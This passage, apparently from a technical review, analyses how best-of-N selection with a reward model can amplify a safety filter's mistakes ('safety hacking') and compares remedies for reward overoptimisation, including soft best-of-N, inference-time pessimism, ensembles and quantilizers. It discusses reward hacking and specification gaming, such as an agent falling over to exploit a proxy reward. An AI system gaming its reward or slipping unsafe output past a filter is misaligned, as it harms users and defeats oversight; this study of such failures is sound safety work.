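With one candidate, the rate of safety hacking was 0.023, close to the expected 1 in 40, counting only the trials in which the filter accepted something. With 8,192 candidates, the rate was 0.9996. The average true reward of the selected answers fell from about 0.786 to 0.200, which is the true reward of the unsafe kind of answer.

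An example with 1,000 candidates helps explain the rise. The filter accepts about 390 safe answers and ten unsafe ones. The best reward score among the safe answers is typically about 1.4. An unsafe answer's true reward is only 0.2, but the error in its score varies so much that it has about a 12% chance of scoring above 1.4. With ten such answers, at least one beats every safe answer about 70% of the time. At N = 8,192, the filter accepts about 80 unsafe answers, while the best safe score has risen only to about 1.5.

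The outcome depends heavily on the spread of the error on the unsafe answers. These are the rates of safety hacking at N = 8,192.

| Standard deviation of reward error on unsafe answers | Rate of safety hacking |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.697 |
| 1.0 | 0.9996 |
| 1.2 | 0.9998 |

In the first row, the reward model was equally accurate on both kinds of accepted answer. Safety hacking had disappeared by N = 32, and the selected answers reached a true reward of 0.8. A large N therefore made the system safer in this version, although the filter was the same and still accepted 1% of unsafe answers.

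#### Choosing at random among the accepted answers

The simulation also included a control that picked an accepted answer at random, without using the reward score. Its rate of safety hacking stayed near 2.5% at every N, because sampling more candidates increases the numbers of safe and unsafe accepted answers by the same factor.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a matching result for correct and incorrect answers. For a given task, if a program picks at random among the answers that a checker accepts, the share of correct picks doesn't depend on N. A larger N only makes the checker more likely to accept at least one answer. If the program instead picks the top-scoring accepted answer, the chance that it is correct approaches, as N grows, the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range. That share can be higher or lower than the average among accepted answers.

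Random choice therefore avoids amplification but can't reduce contamination. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already described the same limit for programs that draw new solutions until one passes a test. If the test sometimes accepts wrong solutions, no amount of resampling lowers the chance that an accepted solution is wrong.

### The experiment with language models

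Wachi and colleagues then tested constrained best-of-N on 714 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench, and set aside another 179 for calibration. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model generated 256 answers to each prompt. They also used three other models in the experiment.

- Llama Guard 3 was the filter. It accepted an answer if it gave it at most a 5% chance of being unsafe.
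- Beaver, a reward model from the Safe RLHF project, ranked the accepted answers.
- The HarmBench classifier, which played no part in the selection, judged whether the returned answer was unsafe.

The researchers put each prompt's candidates in 100 random orders and averaged the results. They report the rate of safety hacking among cases where the filter accepted at least one answer.

The rate rose from 9.1% with a single candidate to 13.4% with 256 candidates ranked by Beaver. There was no comparable rise when the answer was chosen at random from the accepted ones. As the number of candidates grew, Beaver scored the selected answers higher, but GPT-5 mini, which rated them for both safety and usefulness, rated them lower.

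The researchers then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and kept the candidates, the filter's decisions and the safety labels the same. This time the rate fell, from 9.1% to 6.8%.

#### Where the unsafe answers came from

Constrained best-of-N can return an unsafe answer in two ways. The accepted pool may contain only unsafe answers, or it may contain both safe and unsafe answers and the reward model may rank an unsafe one first. The table shows the two cases separately (some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding).

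| Selection | Only unsafe answers accepted | Unsafe answer beat a safe one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 9.1% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 256, Beaver | 1.6% | 11.7% | 13.4% |
| Best of 256, Skywork | 1.6% | 5.3% | 6.8% |

Sampling more answers made the filter more likely to accept at least one safe answer. With 256 candidates, it did so in all but 1.6% of cases. A reward model that always ranked a safe answer first when one was available would therefore have cut safety hacking to 1.6%. Beaver ranked an unsafe answer first so often that the system did worse than with a single candidate. Skywork ranked an unsafe answer first less than half as often as Beaver.

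The score distributions fit the theory. Among the accepted answers, unsafe ones received very high Beaver scores more often than safe ones. With Skywork, safe answers received very high scores more often.

#### A second filter

With ShieldGemma as the filter instead of Llama Guard, the pattern was similar but the rise in safety hacking was smaller. The researchers set ShieldGemma's threshold so that it accepted about the same share of candidates as Llama Guard, roughly 82%. With Beaver ranking the answers, safety hacking rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. Cases with only unsafe answers fell from 12.1% to 1.0%, while cases in which an unsafe answer beat a safe one rose from zero to 13.8%. The standard errors of the two totals are 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, so the overall rise is weak evidence taken alone, but the shift between the two causes is much clearer.

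These rates understate the increase in unsafe answers because they leave out prompts for which the filter rejected every candidate. ShieldGemma did this on 14.2% of prompts with one candidate and 1.3% with 256. As a share of all prompts, unsafe answers therefore rose from roughly 10% to roughly 15%. A refusal would have been harmless when no candidate passed, so part of the harm from a large N comes from giving the filter more chances to pass an unsafe answer by mistake.

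### Why the two reward models had opposite effects

The experiment shows that a larger N can make constrained best-of-N either safer or more dangerous, depending on how the reward model ranks the unsafe responses that the filter misses. It doesn't show why Beaver and Skywork ranked these responses differently, but their training is a plausible reason.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They trained the Beaver reward model only on the helpfulness rankings, and trained a separate cost model to judge harm. In one of their examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and a full, well-organised answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. They designed the reward and cost models to work together, but constrained best-of-N uses the safety filter in place of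 the cost model. If an unsafe answer passes the filter, Beaver has not been trained to lower its score for being harmful.

*BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the dataset of that name, reports that a helpfulness reward of this kind had no significant correlation with the safety labels. Even with an overall correlation near zero, the reward could still strongly favour unsafe answers at the top of the ranking, which is the only part that matters when N is large.

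Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained Skywork on people's general preferences, using 26 million curated pairs of answers. In such data, a refusal can be the preferred answer to a dangerous request. The researchers also tested the model on safety, among other qualities.

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) gives more direct evidence that training determines the ranking. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both. The table shows how often the models preferred the right answer in two tests. The right answer is a refusal of a dangerous request in the first test, and a reply to a harmless question that a cautious system might refuse in the second.

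| Training data | Preferred refusing a dangerous request | Preferred answering a harmless question |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.2% | 91.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 95.8% | 5.8% |
| Both | 41.6% | 63.9% |

The models trained only on helpfulness almost always ranked compliance with a dangerous request above a refusal. Those trained only on harmlessness did the reverse, but they also ranked refusals of reasonable questions above helpful answers, so using one to rank the accepted answers would defeat the purpose of having a separate reward score. Models trained on both still ranked the dangerous answer higher in more than half of the pairs, so a developer can't assume that a reward model is suitable just because its training data included safety. But these models were much smaller than Beaver and Skywork, and the pairs in the test had not passed through a safety filter.

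A reward model's overall accuracy on a safety benchmark may also be a poor guide, because the filter would reject most of the benchmark's answers before the ranking stage. A more informative test takes human-labelled answers that the filter has accepted and compares the reward model's top choices with random ones. If the top choices are unsafe more often, the ranking is amplifying the filter's mistakes.

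### How far the results carry

The language model experiment used only harmful requests, on which helpfulness and safety conflict unusually sharply. A model produces far fewer unsafe answers to everyday prompts, so safety hacking would probably be rarer on them. The reward ranking is used to improve answers to everyday prompts, and the experiment did not measure that benefit.

Only one model generated the candidates, and another model's unsafe answers might be easier or harder for the filter to detect. Stroebl and colleagues found that, on two programming benchmarks, how often tests passed faulty code was strongly correlated with the accuracy of the model that wrote it. A contamination rate measured on one model may therefore not apply to another.

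The safety labels came from an automatic judge, the HarmBench classifier. *HarmBench* (2024) says it was trained on labels from GPT-4 and performed similarly to GPT-4 on a set of human-labelled answers. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports that it agreed with people 82.5% of the time on that set. An error rate of 17.5% is large compared with a rise of 4.3 percentage points, from 9.1% to 13.4%. In every case of safety hacking in the experiment, Llama Guard accepted an answer that the HarmBench classifier labelled unsafe, and Llama Guard was probably right in some of those cases.

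The comparison between Beaver and Skywork is more reliable than the absolute rates, because both used the same labels. But the judge's errors could still distort the comparison if one reward model favours answers that the judge tends to misclassify. Human labels for the answers each reward model selected would show whether this happened.

The favourable result for Skywork has been shown only up to 256 candidates. A few unsafe answers with extremely high scores could reverse it at a larger N, and a pool of 256 would often contain none of them. Averaging over 100 random orders doesn't help at N = 256, because every order contains the same candidates.

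Both the theory and the experiments assume that the system samples all candidates independently, filters them once and ranks them once. Wachi and colleagues suggest that methods such as beam search, which repeatedly steer towards high scores, could amplify the filter's mistakes more, but they didn't test this.

### How this differs from ranking by the safety score alone

When a safety filter is followed by a reward ranking, an unsafe answer is selected if it passes the filter and gets the highest reward among the answers that pass. Best-of-N on a safety score selects an unsafe answer only if it has the highest safety score in the pool.

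In the toy problem, safe answers have a safety score of 0.95 and unsafe answers that pass the filter have 0.90, so ranking by that score alone returns a safe answer whenever the pool contains one. The chance that a pool of N candidates contains no safe answer is 0.61^N, or about 0.7% with ten candidates. With 8,192 candidates, ranking by safety alone would practically never return an unsafe answer, while the filter followed by the reward ranking almost always does.

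A small change to the scores would reverse the comparison. If the filter gave the unsafe 1% a score of 0.97, ranking 100 candidates by safety would return an unsafe answer about 63% of the time. Filtering and then ranking with a reward model that was equally accurate on safe and unsafe answers would hardly ever select the unsafe ones, because their true reward is low. So a reward ranking can correct the filter's mistakes as well as amplify them.

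Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's SORRY-Bench results resemble the original version of the toy problem, since the safest-answer rule picked more safe answers than either filter they tried.

The two rules also need different checks. A developer who filters and then ranks by reward should have people read the accepted answers with the highest rewards, whose safety scores may be ordinary.

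## What limits overoptimisation, and what does each remedy cost?

The simplest way to limit overoptimisation is to sample fewer candidates. This uses less computing power, but it also reduces the improvement on every prompt where the score is reliable. Other remedies keep a large pool of candidates but select from it less aggressively, adjust the score before selecting, or combine several scores.

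To compare the remedies, we can add safety scores to an earlier example. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are safe and score 0.8, 29% are unsafe and score 0.2, and 1% are unsafe but score 0.95. Best-of-4 then returns a safe answer 95% of the time, but best-of-500 does so only 1% of the time.

### Choosing more softly

Soft best-of-N samples and scores N candidates as usual, but then draws one at random, with better odds for higher scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which introduced the method, gives candidate i the probability

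e^(sᵢ/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + … + e^(s_N/T))

where sᵢ is the candidate's score and T is a temperature, much like the one used for drawing tokens. With T close to zero, the method is almost the same as best-of-N. With a very high T, every candidate is about equally likely, so the result is like a single random answer. At T = 0.2, a candidate that scores 0.95 is about twice as likely to win as one that scores 0.80. At T = 0.02, it is about 1,800 times as likely.

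In the example, as N grows, the chance of a safe answer now settles at a level that depends on T, rather than falling towards zero.

| Temperature T | Chance of a safe answer with a very large N |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 94% |
| 0.05 | 78% |
| 0.02 | 4% |

As N grows, the output approaches the distribution with the highest average score for its KL divergence from the reference model. For scores between 0 and 1, the gap between the two distributions is at most sinh²(1/(2T))/N nats. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 nats takes 14 candidates at T = 0.5 and about 55,000 at T = 0.1. The distribution being approached is optimal for the selection score, not for true safety, so reaching it doesn't help if the temperature is too low for the quality of the score.

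Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, a method with only one setting, μ. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many candidates. Since μ doesn't have to be a whole number, the developer can adjust the strength of selection smoothly. When raw scores are replaced by their ranks, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score.

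The method is efficient, but it can still overoptimise the score. If μ is too large, true safety falls, just as it does when N is too large. In the example, the best μ is about 4.3 and gives a 93% chance of a safe answer. This is slightly lower than with best-of-4, because the number of candidates varies around the best value.

### Finding the turning point

All of these methods need to be tuned well. HedgeTune, a program by Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the point at which harder selection stops raising the true reward.

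1. The developer collects a set of answers and obtains both a selection score and a true score for each.
2. The program replaces the selection scores with ranks between 0 and 1.
3. For a given setting, it calculates whether slightly harder selection would raise or lower the average true score.
4. It searches for the setting at which the change is zero. For best-of-N, it rounds the result to a whole number.

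For soft best-of-N with a large pool, the turning point is where a higher rank among the selected answers no longer goes with a higher true score. For best-of-N in the example, the turning point is at N = 3.92, so the program would recommend four candidates.

Khalaf and colleagues tried all three selection methods on the small trained proxies described earlier. With a well-chosen temperature, soft best-of-N reached the peak true reward and avoided the later fall in that reward.

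HedgeTune needs true scores, which Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting once, from a language model judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. But either one is another proxy, and if it shares the selection score's errors, HedgeTune will set the selection pressure too high. Human safety labels avoid this problem, but a small labelled set may contain none of the rare answers that wrongly get top scores. HedgeTune would then find no turning point and choose the largest N available.

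A single setting also has to serve every prompt, although the score may be much more reliable on some subjects than on others.

### Staying close to the reference model

A developer can also penalise candidates that are unlike what the reference model usually writes. This assumes the score is more reliable on typical answers, so an unusual answer with a very high score deserves suspicion.

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, do this by adding a second term to each candidate's score:

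score + β × average similarity to all the candidates

The similarity is the cosine between text embeddings, and β sets its weight. The method is plain best-of-N when β = 0 and becomes minimum Bayes risk decoding, a machine translation technique that returns the most representative candidate, when β is very large.

Suppose four of five candidates have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and the fifth has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. The average similarity, including each candidate's similarity of 1 to itself, is 0.72 for each of the four and 0.36 for the fifth. If the fifth scores 0.95 and the best of the others scores 0.91, the fifth wins with β = 0.1 but loses with β = 0.2.

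Jinnai and colleagues found that a penalty based on KL divergence usually did no better than plain best-of-N, even though probability is a more obvious measure of what is typical than embeddings are. "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" have nearly the same embedding but count as entirely different outputs when probabilities are used.

Jinnai and colleagues tested their method with up to 128 candidates, two reference models and three proxy reward models. The test prompts came from AlpacaFarm and from Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness collections. The method beat plain best-of-N in most settings, including on prompts about harm, as scored by a stronger reward model that served as the gold standard. The results on harm make this study more relevant to safety than most of the evidence on overoptimisation. But the gold standard was a general reward model, not a person, and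 the researchers had also used its scores on separate prompts to choose β.

The best β varied widely. For the harmlessness prompts it was 2 with two of the proxies and 20 with the third. For the helpfulness prompts it was 0.05, 0.1 and 20. Some of this variation may reflect the scale of each proxy's scores. Since 20 was the largest value the researchers tried, the best β for the third proxy may have been higher. However, they needed only about ten development prompts to find a β close to the best one.

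Jinnai and colleagues list speed as a limitation, because comparing every pair of N candidates takes time proportional to N². Yu and colleagues consider this impractical even for moderate N. With cosine similarity, though, a program can get exactly the same result without pairwise comparisons by scaling each embedding to length 1, averaging the scaled embeddings, and taking the dot product of each one with that average.

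A more serious problem for safety is that typical answers may be dangerous. If an attack makes a model comply in nine candidates out of ten, the penalty lowers the score of the one refusal because it differs from the rest.

#### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues designed a cautious rule, inference-time pessimism, to achieve the best possible guarantee. It limits how much selection can raise the probability of any answer. A setting β again controls the caution.

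1. A program samples N candidates and scores them.
2. It finds a cut-off λ such that the weights max(0, (score − λ)/β) average exactly 1 across the candidates.
3. It goes through a fresh set of candidates one by one and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first one it accepts. (In their experiments, Huang and colleagues reused the original candidates.)
4. If it accepts none, it returns one more random answer. A developer selecting for safety could return a fixed refusal here, as Safety Game does.

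A candidate's weight is roughly the factor by which the method multiplies its probability. In the example, with β = 0.1 and a large N, the cut-off is 0.66. The low-scoring unsafe answers get a weight of 0, the safe answers 1.39 and the falsely top-scoring answers 2.89. Best-of-500, by contrast, can make an answer up to 500 times as likely. With these weights, the returned answer is safe 97% of the time, even with a million candidates. Lowering β to 0.01 makes the method less cautious and reduces this figure to 84%.

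The weight grows in a straight line with the score, whereas in soft best-of-N it grows exponentially. This is why the method is less vulnerable to a few extreme scores. With C as the coverage coefficient and ε² as the average squared error, and leaving out constant factors, the shortfall from a better model is at most

√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β

None of these terms grows with N. If C is 4 and ε is 0.01, setting β to 0.005 makes each term 0.02. The error term for best-of-N, √(N × ε²), is 0.02 at N = 4 and reaches 1 at N = 10,000.

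Huang and colleagues call this property "scaling-monotonic", but extra candidates can still make the method worse if it starts out doing better than its guarantee. They can't push it below the guaranteed level. The guarantee also requires a fairly large pool, with at least a few hundred candidates when β = 0.005 and rewards are between 0 and 1.

The following results show how much each method improved accuracy over a single answer, in per cent, for the Phi-3-Mini language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

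| Reward model (parameters) | Pessimism, best β | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | 0.9 | −5.6 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Llama (3 billion) | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | 12.4 | 13.1 |

Pessimism helped most with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. Huang and colleagues also tuned β but not N, which favours pessimism in the comparison. Many of the differences across their experiments were not statistically significant. A developer who can find a good N by testing may therefore gain little from the method, since its main benefit is protection when N is too large.

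### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues consider inference-time pessimism too conservative, because it restrains all high-scoring answers, including those scored correctly. Their method, caution, estimates how unfamiliar each answer is to the reward model and lowers its score accordingly.

The method needs a second, smaller network. For each answer, the reward model produces a list of internal numbers partway through its calculation. The developer trains the small network to predict those numbers, using ordinary answers from the reference model. It should then predict well on answers like those and badly on unusual ones. The final score is

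reward score − λ × squared prediction error

and the program returns the candidate with the highest result. Training needs prompts but no labels. At selection time, the extra calculation costs about as much as scoring each candidate with the reward model.

Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K problems, then tested it on three benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 512 candidates.

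| Benchmark | Reward score only | Reward score with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty more than reversed the damage from hard selection, raising accuracy above 79.3%, the best result at any N with the reward score alone. On the other two benchmarks, selecting answers by familiarity alone worked better than combining familiarity with the reward score. The penalty can limit the damage from a bad reward score, but on tasks like the latter two, the developer would do better to drop that score.

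Part of the gain probably comes from formatting. The wrong laundry answer described earlier, which ignored the required format, fell from first place to 996th out of 1,000. A short, correct answer that followed the format rose from 976th to first. If typical answers follow the format, a penalty on unfamiliarity will favour answers that follow it, even if the penalty can't detect faulty reasoning.

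The method is fairly insensitive to its settings. On GSM8K, accuracy with 512 candidates stayed at about 80% or 81% when the penalty made up between 60% and 100% of the combined score. Making the small network larger improved its predictions of the internal numbers but made selection slightly worse, because the network then also predicted well on unusual answers.

The penalty's weakness for safety is that it depends on how unfamiliar an answer is, not how unsafe. A dangerous answer in the model's usual style gets no penalty, and an excellent but unusual warning may get a large one. The developer also needs access to the scoring model's internals, so the method can't be used with a judge available only through an API.

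### Combining several scores

An answer that one reward model overrates is less likely to be selected if other reward models with different weaknesses also score it. A group of reward models used together is called an ensemble. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) both tested ensembles. *Helping or Herding?* concludes that they mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

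Averaging cancels only the errors that scorers make independently. Suppose each score equals true safety plus an error with variance v, and the errors of any two scorers have a correlation of r. The average of K scores then has an error variance of

v × (r + (1 − r)/K)

As K grows, the second part shrinks towards zero, but v × r remains. The table uses the normal model from the section on matching metrics, in which a single score has a correlation of 0.5 with true safety. Gains are in standard deviations.

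| Scores averaged | Correlation between errors | Gain in true safety from best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.01 |
| Unlimited | 0.6 | 1.06 |

Using five scorers with independent errors instead of one increases the gain from selection by more than half. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the increase is only about 15%, and adding more scorers barely helps.

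Language model judges share errors, such as the bias towards apologies described earlier, so choosing judges with opposing biases is more useful than adding judges of the same kind.

A stricter version takes the lowest score instead of the average, so a single low score can rule out a candidate. This helps if at least one scorer detects the flaw. But the strictest scorer then largely determines the result, and one that gives all medical advice low scores would push the system towards refusals.

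Scoring 16 candidates with five judges takes 80 scorings per prompt but no extra generation. The compute required is therefore modest when the judges are small classifiers and considerable when they are large language models.

### Choosing at random among the best candidates

A developer who doesn't trust the very top of the ranking can choose at random from a wider group of high-scoring candidates, such as the best tenth. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called an agent that chooses its actions this way a quantilizer. Quantilizers are meant to be a safer alternative to maximisers. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

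The appeal is a bound on harm that holds however bad the score is. Let D(a) be the reference model's probability of giving answer a, Q(a) the probability after selection, and h(a) the harm the answer does, which is never negative. Choosing at random from the top share q can't make any answer more than 1/q times as likely, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × h(a)

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of a single random answer. If a model gives a catastrophic answer once in 10,000 tries, choosing at random from the top-scoring tenth of its answers produces a catastrophic one at most once in 1,000 tries. The same bound holds when a program samples 100 candidates and picks one of the best ten at random, or samples 1,000 and picks one of the best 100. With best-of-N, the factor is N, so the bound grows with the number of candidates.

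The bound is much less useful for common harms. In the example, 30% of answers are unsafe, so for q = 0.1 the bound is 300%. The actual results are better, but they depend heavily on q.

| Share kept (q) | Average score of returned answer | Chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.803 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.815 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.950 | 100% |

*Embedded Agency* criticises quantilizers because a developer can keep narrowing the selection and see apparent improvement while the risk grows, and the system may then fail suddenly. In the table, the score rises every time the share shrinks, so a developer could not detect the growing risk from the score alone.

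Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that no method does better than quantilization in the worst case if the score may overstate an answer's true value but can't understate it by more than a fixed amount. If the score can also understate the value without limit, the average error may be small only because underestimates cancel out huge overestimates. Not selecting at all then gives the best guarantee.

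Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, using human play as the source of ordinary behaviour. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise it fell over instead of moving forward. Quantilizers beat the maximising agent in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, a quantilizer trained on the top 1% of play did substantially better in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two, although according to the paper's abstract they outperformed the baselines. For a language model, the equivalent of imitation is returning a single random answer, so a selection method may avoid a maximiser's failures and still be no better than not selecting at all.

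### Caution after a safety filter

When a developer ranks candidates by reward after a safety filter, they can make the ranking more cautious. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* does this with constrained pessimistic sampling, an adaptation of inference-time pessimism. The method discards the candidates that fail the filter, limits the reward scores of the rest to a fixed range, weights each one by the same formula as before, and draws one at random using those weights.

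Let κ be the share of unsafe answers among those the filter accepts. With a very large pool, the chance of returning an unsafe answer is at most

κ + √((range/β) × κ × (1 − κ))

where the range is the distance between the highest and lowest reward scores allowed. A similar bound that doesn't depend on N covers pools of any size. In the toy problem from the previous section, κ is 2.5%. If β equals the range, the bound is 18%, whereas constrained best-of-8,192 returned an unsafe answer almost every time.

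The bound starts from κ, so it can't compensate for a poor filter. It can also be very loose. In the language model experiment, 9.1% of accepted answers were unsafe. For a prompt with that rate and the same β, the bound would be 38%, while 13.4% of the answers selected by ordinary constrained best-of-256 with the Beaver reward model were actually unsafe.

Beaver tended to give unsafe answers very high rewards. With it, the cautious method kept the rate of unsafe answers closer to the rate for a random accepted answer than constrained best-of-N did. But the cautious method did worse than constrained best-of-N with Skywork, which tended to rank safe answers higher. Constrained best-of-256 with Skywork reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 9.1% for a single candidate to 6.8%, while the cautious method reduced it only to 8.7%.

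Softer selection therefore helps only when the highest-scoring outputs tend to be less safe than those with somewhat lower scores. If errors are normally distributed and independent of true safety, harder selection keeps improving true safety, and softening it loses some of that gain. For example, if the score has a correlation of 0.5 with true safety, best-of-1,000 raises true safety by 1.62 standard deviations on average, whereas choosing at random from the top tenth raises it by 0.88.

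### Comparing the remedies

A developer can reduce N or select less strictly by score without any new models, but needs true labels to decide by how much. Methods that adjust the score can keep more of the benefit of a large pool, but they rely on a second signal, such as similarity or familiarity, which may also be wrong.

| Remedy | What it needs | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer candidates | A good choice of N | Overrated answers common enough to appear in a small pool |
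| Soft best-of-N or best-of-Poisson | A good temperature or μ | Overrated answers, if selection is still too hard |
| HedgeTune | True scores for a calibration set | Failures too rare for that set, and differences between prompts |
| Regularised best-of-N | An embedding model and a tuned β | Unsafe answers that resemble the other candidates |
| Inference-time pessimism | A tuned β and often hundreds of candidates | A limited preference for overrated answers |
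| Caution | A trained predictor and access to the scoring model's internals | Unsafe answers in a familiar style |
| Several scores | More scoring, and scorers with different weaknesses | Errors the scorers share |
| Quantilizer | A good choice of q | Harm that is already common among high-scoring answers |
| Constrained pessimistic sampling | A safety filter and a tuned β | Unsafe answers that the filter accepts |

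None of these remedies fixes a score that consistently ranks unsafe answers above safe ones. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are unsafe and all of them outscore every safe answer. Choosing at random from the top half then returns an unsafe answer 60% of the time, twice the rate without selection. Averaging the score with others that have the same fault doesn't change this. Given enough true labels, HedgeTune would set N to 1, which means no selection.
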